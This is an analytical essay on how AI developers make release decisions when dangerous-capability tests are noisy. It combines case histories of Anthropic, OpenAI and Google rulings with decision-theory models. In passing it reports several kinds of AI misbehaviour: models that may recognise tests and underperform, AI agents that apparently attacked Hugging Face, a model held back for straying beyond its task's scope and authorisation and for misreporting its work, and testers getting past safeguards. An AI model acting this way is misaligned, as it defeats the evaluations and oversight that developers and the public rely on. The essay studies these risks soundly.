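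In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not define ASL-4 in the way the company had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the tests meant to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds, which the 2023 version had also promised. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, outsiders could see the thresholds and the conclusion, but not what test score would have signalled that a model was getting close.

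### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a High rating in biology. It rated the system High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level, including automated monitors that check conversations about biology. The next month, it rated GPT-5 High on the same grounds.

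In April, OpenAI had been less cautious with o3, an earlier model. It reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but released o3 without a High rating. o3 scored near the maximum on one of its four biology tests and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) objected that these results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly don't rule one out. He added that OpenAI never explained what result would have changed its conclusion.

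"On the cusp" is hard to defend under any rule with a safety margin, because a model that close to the threshold is inside the margin unless the tests are very precise. OpenAI did not claim that its tests were. Its treatment of ChatGPT agent fits the theory better, though OpenAI gave no probability in either case.

In February 2026, OpenAI extended the practice to cyber attacks. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, though it again lacked definitive evidence. On AISI's 32-step network, the model completed about 11 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts, according to Anterola and colleagues. OpenAI still released it, with safeguards on risky requests and a separate route for security professionals who verified their identity.

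OpenAI's safeguards had been in use for about two months when GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the same network in April. A company that had waited for a completed attack would have had to build and test its safeguards in a hurry. This is evidence for acting early, although it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was dangerous.

### Google's alert threshold

Google got a similar warning in spring 2025 and made a smaller change. It considered a model's cyber skills dangerous if they could significantly help with high-impact attacks, cutting their cost by a factor of ten or more, and it had set an alert threshold below that level. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google thought a revision within the next few months might reach the dangerous level. Google sped up its work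 on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place, but kept the model available.

Google therefore treated the alert threshold as a signal to prepare, not as a trigger score. Preparing takes little effort and makes sense if the main worry is the next model. But it doesn't address the chance that the current model is already above the danger line and the test missed it. The buffer below that line can't protect against noise if Google releases models that score within it without adding stronger safeguards.

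Stein-Perlman thought the cyber scores were low enough to suggest that the model was not dangerous. He complained that Google published neither its thresholds nor what would change its mind, so outsiders couldn't tell how wide the buffer was. The model Google had warned of did not appear in the next few months. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was still above the alert threshold and below the critical level.

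### Releases that relied on ruling a danger out

A company needs stronger evidence to claim it has ruled out a danger than to add safeguards because it can't rule the danger out. Stein-Perlman argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to provide that evidence. They published test results in which their models often scored well, then concluded that the models were safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

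Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a biological weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing by experts but gave results only for six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. On cyber skills, OpenAI cited its models' failure to do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been too high.

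Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This is weak reassurance, because Opus 4 may be over the capability threshold and a somewhat weaker model may be over it too. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that scores on one biology benchmark were too close to the maximum for the test to rule anything out. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below that benchmark's threshold but did not repeat the warning.

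Weak elicitation made some of these claims even less reliable. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already measured 0.51 for the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

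Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman thinks the model was not dangerous, which would mean Meta was right to release it, although its tests did not support that decision.

He says he cherry-picked his elicitation examples because the companies disclose too little for a systematic check. One reader answered that high thresholds are reasonable because the tests leave out the long memory and continued learning that real work requires, so a model can score very well on them and still be of little practical use. That may be true, but the companies should make that argument themselves and support it with evidence. The same reader could not see how the argument would justify clearing Sonnet 4 while leaving Opus 4 in doubt.

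By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out required more subjective judgements than it would like. For a model over the threshold, the policy required a detailed case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. As with earlier precautionary classifications, this applied a safeguard, in this case a report, without first establishing that the model had crossed the threshold.

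In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The estimate also covers later models, so it can't show that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but it supports Anthropic's decision not to rely on its own conclusion.

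### The change in Anthropic's commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if a model passed a threshold without the required safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, two weeks after those remarks about Opus 4.6. It dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies mainly on published risk reports and plans for future safety work.

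Whether Anthropic pauses now also depends on how capable other companies' unreleased models are, which Anthropic can measure even less well than its own. A developer unsure about both its model and its lead over competitors has two reasons to conclude that the condition for a pause has not been met.

According to Anterola and colleagues, the new version (3.0) also omitted a category of cyber capabilities that could pose serious risks. Version 2.2 had described these capabilities but left the threshold and safeguards for later, and version 3.0 settled neither.

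Risk reports inform outsiders. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports often contain facts that are alarming or embarrassing for the company. He doubts that legally requiring such reports would do much by itself, because a company could comply in name only, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for complying with California's law. Risk reports also lack the main advantage of if-then commitments, under which the developer decides what it will do before it knows the test score.

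### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Two months later, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and did not require this restriction, so the decision rested on the company's judgement. *After Mythos*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes the model as possibly the first frontier model in years that its developer judged too dangerous for general release.

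The tests left little doubt that the model was skilled at hacking, but it was unclear how much damage it would do if released to the public. One external analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite estimated that its skill at writing exploits was about seven months ahead of the trend, but found its advantage in discovering flaws less clear.

The biology results were harder to interpret. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card, the model scored 0.574 on a test of practical virology, compared with 0.221 for human experts. But when people in a trial used the model to write virology protocols, their work contained 4.3 critical failures on average, and nobody produced a complete protocol. With the two previous models, the average was 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6. Unless Opus 4.6 was really less helpful than Opus 4.5, chance or differences between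 the participants can shift the average by a full critical failure, so the improvement to 4.3 is less informative than it looks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later claimed that by holding back its Mythos models, the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, attributes the claim to Reuters. It also reports that members of a Discord group gained access to the model on the first day. If so, access was less tightly restricted than the defenders-first strategy in *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

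OpenAI chose differently with GPT-5.5, releasing it to the public in April with safeguards against cyber misuse. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's network. They also report that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of ten, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish a real difference. The published counts for GPT-5.5 also differ. The models' scores on this network therefore don't explain why only GPT-5.5 was released to the public.

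Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI and AISI independently identified a meaningful capability threshold at these first completions. OpenAI's ratings don't fit that account, because it had already rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in February, when that model had never finished the network, and it rated no model Critical until September. Anthropic, which imposed the tighter restriction, had no cyber threshold.

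Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum standard would have treated the two models alike. It calls for stronger safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's completion rate is above zero. An exact lower bound is above zero after any success, so a single lucky attempt can still decide the result, which they use the bound to prevent. A model that completes the task 5 percent of the time would need the safeguards after about 40 percent of ten-attempt tests. A stricter standard would require the bound to exceed some higher rate, but they avoid this because any particular rate would be harder to defend.

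They also estimate that keeping the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require limiting exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access brings. This implies that unrestricted public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. The inputs are illustrative, and the $1 billion figure comes from a California law that applies it to single incidents, not annual harm. Still, both companies could measure how far their restrictions reduce exposure. Neither has shown that its restrictions bring exposure close to 1.5 percent, and AISI had needed only six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

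### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the company's highest danger level, in cyber skills. That level requires safeguards even during development, so adding filters at launch would not have been enough. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

OpenAI settled the question on September 1, when it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to widen access soon after. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

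This is the only precautionary decision described here in which the developer later concluded that the same model really was over the Critical threshold. The developer took 25 days to reach that conclusion. During that time, the precaution protected against theft or misuse of the model from inside the company, and a rule requiring proof would not have provided that protection.

It is difficult to tell how much the inconclusive tests delayed OpenAI's training. In August, OpenAI also paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. But in July it had discovered that its own agents had probably carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which would have given it reason to stop and tighten its controls even if Astra had been clearly below the Critical level.

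### Delays for other reasons

Developers also hold models back because of how they behave. In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of a task and the user's authorisation, or on telling the user what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on the trade-off. A model that stays strictly within scope may give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models. The test result was reasonably clear, so we can learn little from it about how OpenAI handles noisy results.

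At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several separate delays at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

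Some news reports confused the training delay with a delay to releases. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on releases but applies the six-week figure to them instead of to training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also describes a paused release but then gives the details of the training delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two.

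Anthropic did not withdraw any existing model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its whole line-up was still available on December 1, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9. The pause on releases must therefore have started after November 9 or not covered those two models.

Only the limit on internal use resembles waiting for a better test. Anthropic paused releases because it assumed the new models were capable enough to need good safeguards and found that the safeguards fell short. This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work, though the company no longer promises to pause in every such case. Amodei gave the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment as reasons for the training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*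 (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October and described it as a way to protect the weights from theft. The decision therefore came before the essay that publicised it.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic expects to make up some of the time through smaller research projects, which Rojas notes it has not paused. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the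 essay was published, according to WPXI, though other news may have contributed.

### The cases compared

The table covers the six cases in which a developer's tests left a dangerous capability, or the harm it could do, in doubt.

| Model | What the tests left open | Response | Cost the developer gave | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Whether a revision would soon reach the critical cyber level | Kept it available and sped up work on safeguards | None | Gemini 3 Pro still below the level, by Google's account |
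| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Significant help with weapons | Released with ASL-3 safeguards | None | No clear benefit to novices in a laboratory trial, with a wide interval |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Meaningful help to novices in biology | Released with High safeguards | None | The same trial |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cyber skill | Released with High safeguards | None | GPT-5.5 finished AISI's network two months later |
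| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Damage if the public had access | Selected partners only | Part of a lead of several months | More completed attacks by a newer checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber skill | Tighter internal controls, then a limited release | Two-week pause in some training, partly for other reasons | OpenAI rated it Critical after 25 days |

None of the six decisions came with a published probability that the model was over the capability threshold. Opus 4 is the only model for which the developer published a spread for the scores its decision depended on. Two cases have a stated loss of time, but none has a stated financial cost. Without a probability, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they treated an unsafe release as ten times or a thousand times as bad as needlessly holding a model back.

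## Whether a developer is in the position of a prudent saver

We can ask whether the theory of saving describes the problem these companies faced even without published probabilities or cost ratios. A prudent saver gives a noisy signal less weight and then keeps something in reserve. A developer seems to do much the same when it releases a model with safeguards it may not need.

### From saving to release

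The saver spends part of their wealth now and keeps the rest for a period when income is uncertain. For a developer, letting customers use a model, which earns money and benefits the public, corresponds to spending. The distance from the model's true capability to the danger line above it corresponds to future income. A high test score is therefore bad news for the developer, as a hint of a pay cut is for the saver.

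| Saving | Release | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Spending now | Use of the model | Other people bear much of the harm |
| Money carried forward | Unused capability, time or safeguards | Each can lose value or go to waste |
| Uncertain future income | Distance up to the danger line | The loss jumps when the model crosses the line |
| Hint about income | Test score | The score may react to the way the developer uses it |
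| Extra saving | Safety margin | The margin comes from a cost ratio, not from prudence |

What the developer saves is harder to identify. One candidate is unused capability, since the developer can release a held model later. But the model loses value as rivals improve theirs, by an amount nobody knows in advance. A held model is therefore an investment with a risky return, and Sandmo showed that risky returns can lower saving as well as raise it.

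Time fits the comparison with saving less well, because saved money is useful later even if the saver has no plan for it, while a delay achieves little unless someone uses it to test the model, improve the safeguards or patch software.

Safeguards resemble insurance more than savings. Savings add the same amount to later spending whether income turns out high or low, but safeguards help mainly if the model is dangerous. A saver therefore needs prudence to save extra, while a developer that only adds up expected losses will pay for safeguards whenever they cost less than the harm they are likely to prevent.

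A developer can also avoid most of the risk by withholding the model entirely, though theft and internal misuse remain possible. A saver has no such option, because nobody can decline an uncertain future income.

In the saving model, one household earns the income, decides how much to spend and bears the consequences. A developer that decides to release an AI model shares the gains with its customers and shareholders, but the victims of an attack may be outside all of these groups. A government deciding on everyone's behalf is more like the saver, as in Gollier and colleagues' model of a society using a possibly toxic product.

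### Losses that fall on other people

Unlike a saver who spends too much this year and is poorer next year, a developer that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the damage, and other people bear the rest.

Suppose the developer in the running example counts only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe release but all of the loss from a needless hold. The loss it counts from an unsafe release falls from 99 to 9.9, and the highest acceptable chance of danger rises from 1 percent to 1/10.9, or 9.2 percent. The trigger rises from 57 to 71, slightly above the danger line. The developer holds back 7 percent of its models instead of 31 percent, and the chance of an unsafe release rises from 0.13 to 0.93 percent.

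The developer's own expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.15, but the total expected loss for everyone rises from 0.41 to 0.97. That is almost as bad as holding back every model, so the test has become nearly worthless to the public, even though the developer is correctly applying the posterior-probability rule to its own losses.

Needless holds also hurt outsiders, because customers go without a useful product. The trigger depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a developer that ignored nine-tenths of both would still set the trigger at 57. If it counted a tenth of the harm but half the loss from a needless hold, the ratio would be about 20 to 1 and the trigger about 66.5.

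A developer may resemble a prudent saver because a large enough disaster would hurt it too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that care only about profit and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. When the risk is high enough, that threat alone gives them reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies counted any of society's losses. But the model covers only disasters that end the companies' business. A developer would have much less reason for caution about the risk of a biological attack that killed thousands of people but left the company solvent.

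Legal liability could make the developer take more of the harm into account, up to the amount it can pay. If a disaster costs ten times what the developer is worth, even a perfect court can make the developer take only a tenth of that cost into account.

The arithmetic of the saving model still works when the losses are shared, as long as someone includes all of them in the calculation. But a developer's preferences can't settle how much caution is right for everyone its AI model might harm, the way a saver's preferences settle it for the saver.

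### Restraint that comes in degrees

The saver can set aside one unit more or less, and small errors do little damage, whereas the danger line makes release nearly all-or-nothing. Shrinkage alone therefore usually helped the saver but made the releaser worse off when it left the trigger unchanged.

Real safeguards do come in degrees, so suppose the developer can choose their strength q, from 0 (none) to 1 (equivalent to a full hold). Safeguards of strength q remove a share q of the harm and, if the model is safe, cost q² of a needless hold. With a chance p that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is

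(1 − p)q² + 99p(1 − q)

which is smallest at

q = 99p / (2(1 − p))

or at 1 if the formula gives more. The safeguards should have 5 percent of full strength at a score of 46, half at 57 and full strength from about 61. A gradual increase over 15 points replaces the single trigger.

This works because the first safeguards impose little burden relative to the harm they prevent. If the burden were q instead of q², the best choice would again be all or nothing, with a switch at 57. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can choose any development speed from a complete pause to a full race, but the racing and pacing strategies at the centre of the paper use only a pause, a full race, and the speed at which safety research advances. Having intermediate options therefore doesn't by itself make gradual restraint worthwhile. The filters that companies have used on released models do seem to impose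 little burden at first, judging by the small rise in refusals that Anthropic measured.

Even with graded safeguards, shrinkage isn't safe to use alone. A developer that treated its shrunk estimate as certain would use no safeguards until the estimate reached 70, which happens at a score of 90. The developer is in the position of a prudent saver only if the harm, like the safeguards, is gradual.

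Suppose that instead of jumping at 70, the harm from release doubles with every 5 points of capability. It is then proportional to exp(kθ), where k is ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139. If the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance v, then

expected harm = harm at a capability of (μ + kv/2)

The algebra is the same as the saver's, where remaining uncertainty acted like an income cut of γv/2. When v is 50, the developer should treat the model as 3.5 points more capable than the shrunk estimate. A score of 62 therefore shrinks to 56, and the precautionary adjustment raises it to 59.5. Across all the models in the example, raw scores would overstate the average harm by a factor of 2.6, and shrunk scores without the adjustment would understate it by 38 percent.

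The saver's two-step method therefore applies almost exactly to harms that grow gradually, such as fraud that increases with a model's skill, when the safeguards against them can also be added gradually. It fits much less well when one more ability makes a catastrophe possible.

### A forecast that may be wrong

The saver in the worked example has the right prior. A developer's prior may be wrong, because it comes from earlier models and the new model may not follow their trend. The advice for someone who doubts their prior depends on what they want to guard against.

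Suppose releasing a safe model brings a gain of 1, releasing an unsafe one brings a loss of 99, and holding a model brings neither. A developer who applies minimax to these outcomes always holds, whatever the test shows, because any rule that sometimes releases has a negative expected result when the model is dangerous. Montiel Olea and colleagues found a similar result for economic policy, where doing nothing gave the best guarantee.

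Minimax regret instead minimizes the worst expected shortfall from what a fully informed decider would achieve. A needless hold now has a regret of 1. The worst cases are at the danger line, where a model at 70 counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous, but both have nearly the same chance, r, of passing the test. The expected regret is 1 − r for the safe model and 99r for the dangerous one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at r = 1 percent. That gives a trigger of about 47, the same as with no prior.

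| Rule | Trigger | Worst-case loss | Expected loss if the forecast of 50 is right | Expected loss if 65 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with a prior mean of 50 | 57 | 9.8 | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| Minimax regret | 47 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Always hold | – | 1 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| Release one model in 100 at random | – | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row shows a weakness of minimax regret. A developer that ignored the test and released one model in a hundred by lottery would get the same worst-case guarantee as one using the trigger of 47. The guarantee depends entirely on models at the danger line, where the test is useless, and not on how well each rule handles other models. To see that the trigger of 47 is much better than the lottery, the developer needs at least a rough prior over which models are likely.

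The precautionary principle resembles minimax but is looser. In its strong form, it forbids an action that might cause serious harm until someone shows that the action is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and others object that it forbids every option, because inaction can cause serious harm too. For example, a withheld model might have found a software flaw before attackers did, or sped up work on a vaccine.

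In the running example, minimax gives a clear answer only because the table assigns a small loss to a needless hold. If that loss were also 99, both actions would have the same worst case, and minimax would give no reason to prefer either. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who applies the principle without comparing the harms, but not against a developer that has compared them and found an unsafe release far worse.

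Rules for the whole industry raise a similar dilemma. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes people who would delay AI until risk management matures and others who would delay regulation until then. He finds both positions less appealing given that maturity could take decades, and recommends that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and revise them often. This approach suits a developer with a doubtful prior, because the developer can update its forecast and trigger after each model, but it doesn't cover a model that is already waiting for release.

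A saver with a doubtful prior has a milder version of this problem, because the saver loses as much by being too pessimistic as by being too optimistic, while the developer loses far more by underestimating capability than by overestimating it. Shrinkage is still good advice for a developer whose past forecasts have been accurate. But that record should give little reassurance to a developer that is training a new kind of model or using far more computing power than before.

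### Test scores that react to their use

A test score may change once people know that a release depends on it, whereas an employer's hint about next year's pay doesn't depend on how much the employee plans to spend. The team that built the model can choose prompts that elicit less of its ability, or train it to refuse questions similar to those on the test. The model may also recognise the test and underperform.

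Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight to give such data. In their model, a decision-maker wants to match a decision y to a true quality η (eta), but sees only data x that the person being judged can inflate:

y = βx + β₀

x = η + mβγ

Here β is the weight on the data, γ is now the person's ability to game them, and m is how easy they are to game. More weight on the data gives people more reason to inflate them. If everyone inflated them equally, the decision-maker could subtract the inflation. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability, which the decision-maker can't separate from differences in quality.

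When m and both variances are 1 and the two traits are unrelated, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, once β₀ has corrected for the average inflation. The first term is the error from ignoring good information, and the second is the error from gaming.

| Weight on the data | How the decision-maker arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games the data | 1.00 |
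| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting the weight to the latest data until it stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the weight in advance, allowing for how people will respond | 0.29 |

Taking the data at face value does no better here than ignoring them. The best weight is 0.59, which looks too low once people have responded to it, because a regression on the new data would give 0.74. A decision-maker who then raised the weight would encourage more gaming and end up at 0.68. Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all, but Frankel and Kartik show that committing to the lower weight can matter much more in other cases.

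Giving a score low weight resembles shrinkage, but shrinkage corrects for noise already in the score, while committing to a low weight prevents some of the distortion.

Two features of AI tests complicate the advice. First, the most capable models may also be the best at hiding what they can do, which squeezes the scores together. In Frankel and Kartik's formulas, such a connection can push the best weight above 1, in which case a developer should exaggerate differences between scores. Second, the ability to game a test may itself be dangerous. If the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability, the best weight is higher than the one that repeated adjustment leads to. When m is 1, this happens if gaming ability makes up more than 38 percent of what the decision-maker wants to match.

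Deciding whether to approve an applicant is closer to a release decision, and there a more precise test can do harm. In the model in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026), applicants can work to raise their scores, which is easier for good applicants than for bad ones. When a test is already precise, more precision makes this work more likely to lead to approval, so more bad applicants attempt it. This harm then outweighs the benefit of fewer random errors.

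In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly from 5 to 15, and approving an applicant is worth the applicant's quality minus 11. As the noise disappears, every applicant above about 7.8 does enough work to pass, according to their formula, and 45 percent of those approved are bad. The decision-maker gains about 0.28 per applicant, compared with 0.80 if it approved only the good ones.

The cause is partly a lack of commitment. Once the scores are in, the decision-maker has an incentive to set a lenient standard to avoid losing good applicants, and bad applicants anticipate this. If the decision-maker commits beforehand to a standard that only good applicants find worth meeting, more precision always helps. A developer can do the equivalent by having a safety committee fix a strict trigger before the product team starts preparing for the tests. If-then commitments can serve this purpose,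 as long as the company can't rewrite them when a model comes close to the trigger.

The comparison with applicants assumes that making a safe model look safe takes less effort than making a dangerous one look safe. This is plausible when people game the test, since a safe model needs little work to pass. The assumption may not hold when the model itself recognises the test.

A developer can treat its score as the saver treats a hint only if the people who produce the score either gain nothing from changing it or don't know how it will affect the decision. An independent tester with unpublished tasks comes close to meeting this condition. If the product team helped design the test, the saver's formula leaves out the main source of error, which is the team's incentive to change the score.

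### Several developers with similar models

A household's mistake in saving usually doesn't affect others, but when several developers have similar models, the most optimistic one can decide the outcome for everyone by releasing its own. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is dangerous even when everyone wants what is best for the world.

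Suppose five developers each have a model with a true capability of 75, well above the danger line. They test independently and use the trigger of 57. One developer's test gives a score below 57 with a probability of 3.7 percent. The probability that at least one of the five releases its model is

1 − (1 − 0.037)⁵ = 17 percent

With twelve developers, the probability would be 36 percent. None of them has to be reckless or biased, because one unluckily low score is enough. If the tests share some errors, the probability rises more slowly with the number of developers. When half the variance of the noise is common to all five developers' tests, it is about 13 percent.

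Each of the five developers would have to lower its trigger to about 51 to bring their combined chance back to 3.7 percent. Each would then hold back 48 percent of its models instead of 31 percent. The public may lose less from this extra caution than it seems, because a needless hold matters less when another developer offers a similar safe model.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the adjustment by asking what each agent should infer if its estimate is the only one that favours going ahead. In their example, the true value of an action has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each agent observes it with noise of the same variance. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four.

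"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which agents reduce their chance of acting alone until the group as a whole no longer tends to act too often. Developers could do this by sharing results, adjusting their release thresholds or accepting a group decision. If the five developers released a model only when at least three of their scores were below 57, a model with a true score of 75 would be released about once in 2,000 times.

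A rule that lets any one participant block a release has the opposite fault of causing too many needless holds. A model with a capability of 50 has a 24 percent chance of failing one test with a trigger of 57. If any of five independent testers could veto the release, the chance of a needless hold would be 74 percent.

The original version of the curse assumes that each agent acts on its own estimate without considering what the others must have seen. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works out what happens if agents do consider it. They can't all decide never to act, because then the inaction of others would carry no information. In equilibrium, they act on a favourable signal only some of the time. If there are 15 agents, their signals are right 75 percent of the time, and they consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, each should act on a favourable signal about 15 percent of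 the time.

By the same formulas, the chance that someone takes a harmful action falls from 99 percent to 43 percent. But the agents also fail to take a good action 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so the post's conclusion also favours collaboration.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures to conform may have been too strong in the past. The objection is weaker for AI releases where a single mistake can be very large and irreversible than for ordinary products, where being first to try something usually harms nobody.

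The curse also applies only if one release is enough to cause the harm. This condition fits published weights but is a weaker fit for hosted models, where the total harm may depend on how many developers offer access and how well each monitors it.

### Holding back while others race

Competition also weakens the case for one developer alone withholding a model. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, the developer may lose sales without preventing the harm.

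Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance of this happening. Its hold then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and if the loss from a needless hold stays the same, the trigger rises from 57 to 71. But the competitor's release would also give the public most of the benefits of a safe model. For a developer that counts everyone's gains and losses equally, the harm prevented by a hold and the loss from a needless one both fall to a tenth, and the trigger stays at 57. The argument therefore justifies a higher trigger mainly to the extent that the developer counts its own lost sales.

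A developer may reply that the world is safer if a careful company stays in the lead. That could be true, but the belief is convenient for the company, and outsiders can't easily test it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would leave less time for safety research and could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when competition has this effect on companies. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a company can develop AI. When the leading model is ahead of safety, there is a risk of disaster at a rate λ. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. If λ is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three cases:

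- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither company can be relied on to hold back for good.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. In one illustration between the limits, where the risk grows with the distance ahead of safety, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Holding back alone is therefore a small mistake for the leader, but both companies would be better off if they both held back.

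Competition therefore doesn't always rule out restraint, even among companies that care only about profit. But the companies in the model know how large the risk is, whereas developers with noisy tests have to estimate it. If both companies underestimate λ, they may race when better information would have made them stop. In the model, restraint is also harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

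Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also increased the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had predicted that players would be more careful with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, and that attitudes to risk would explain players' choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

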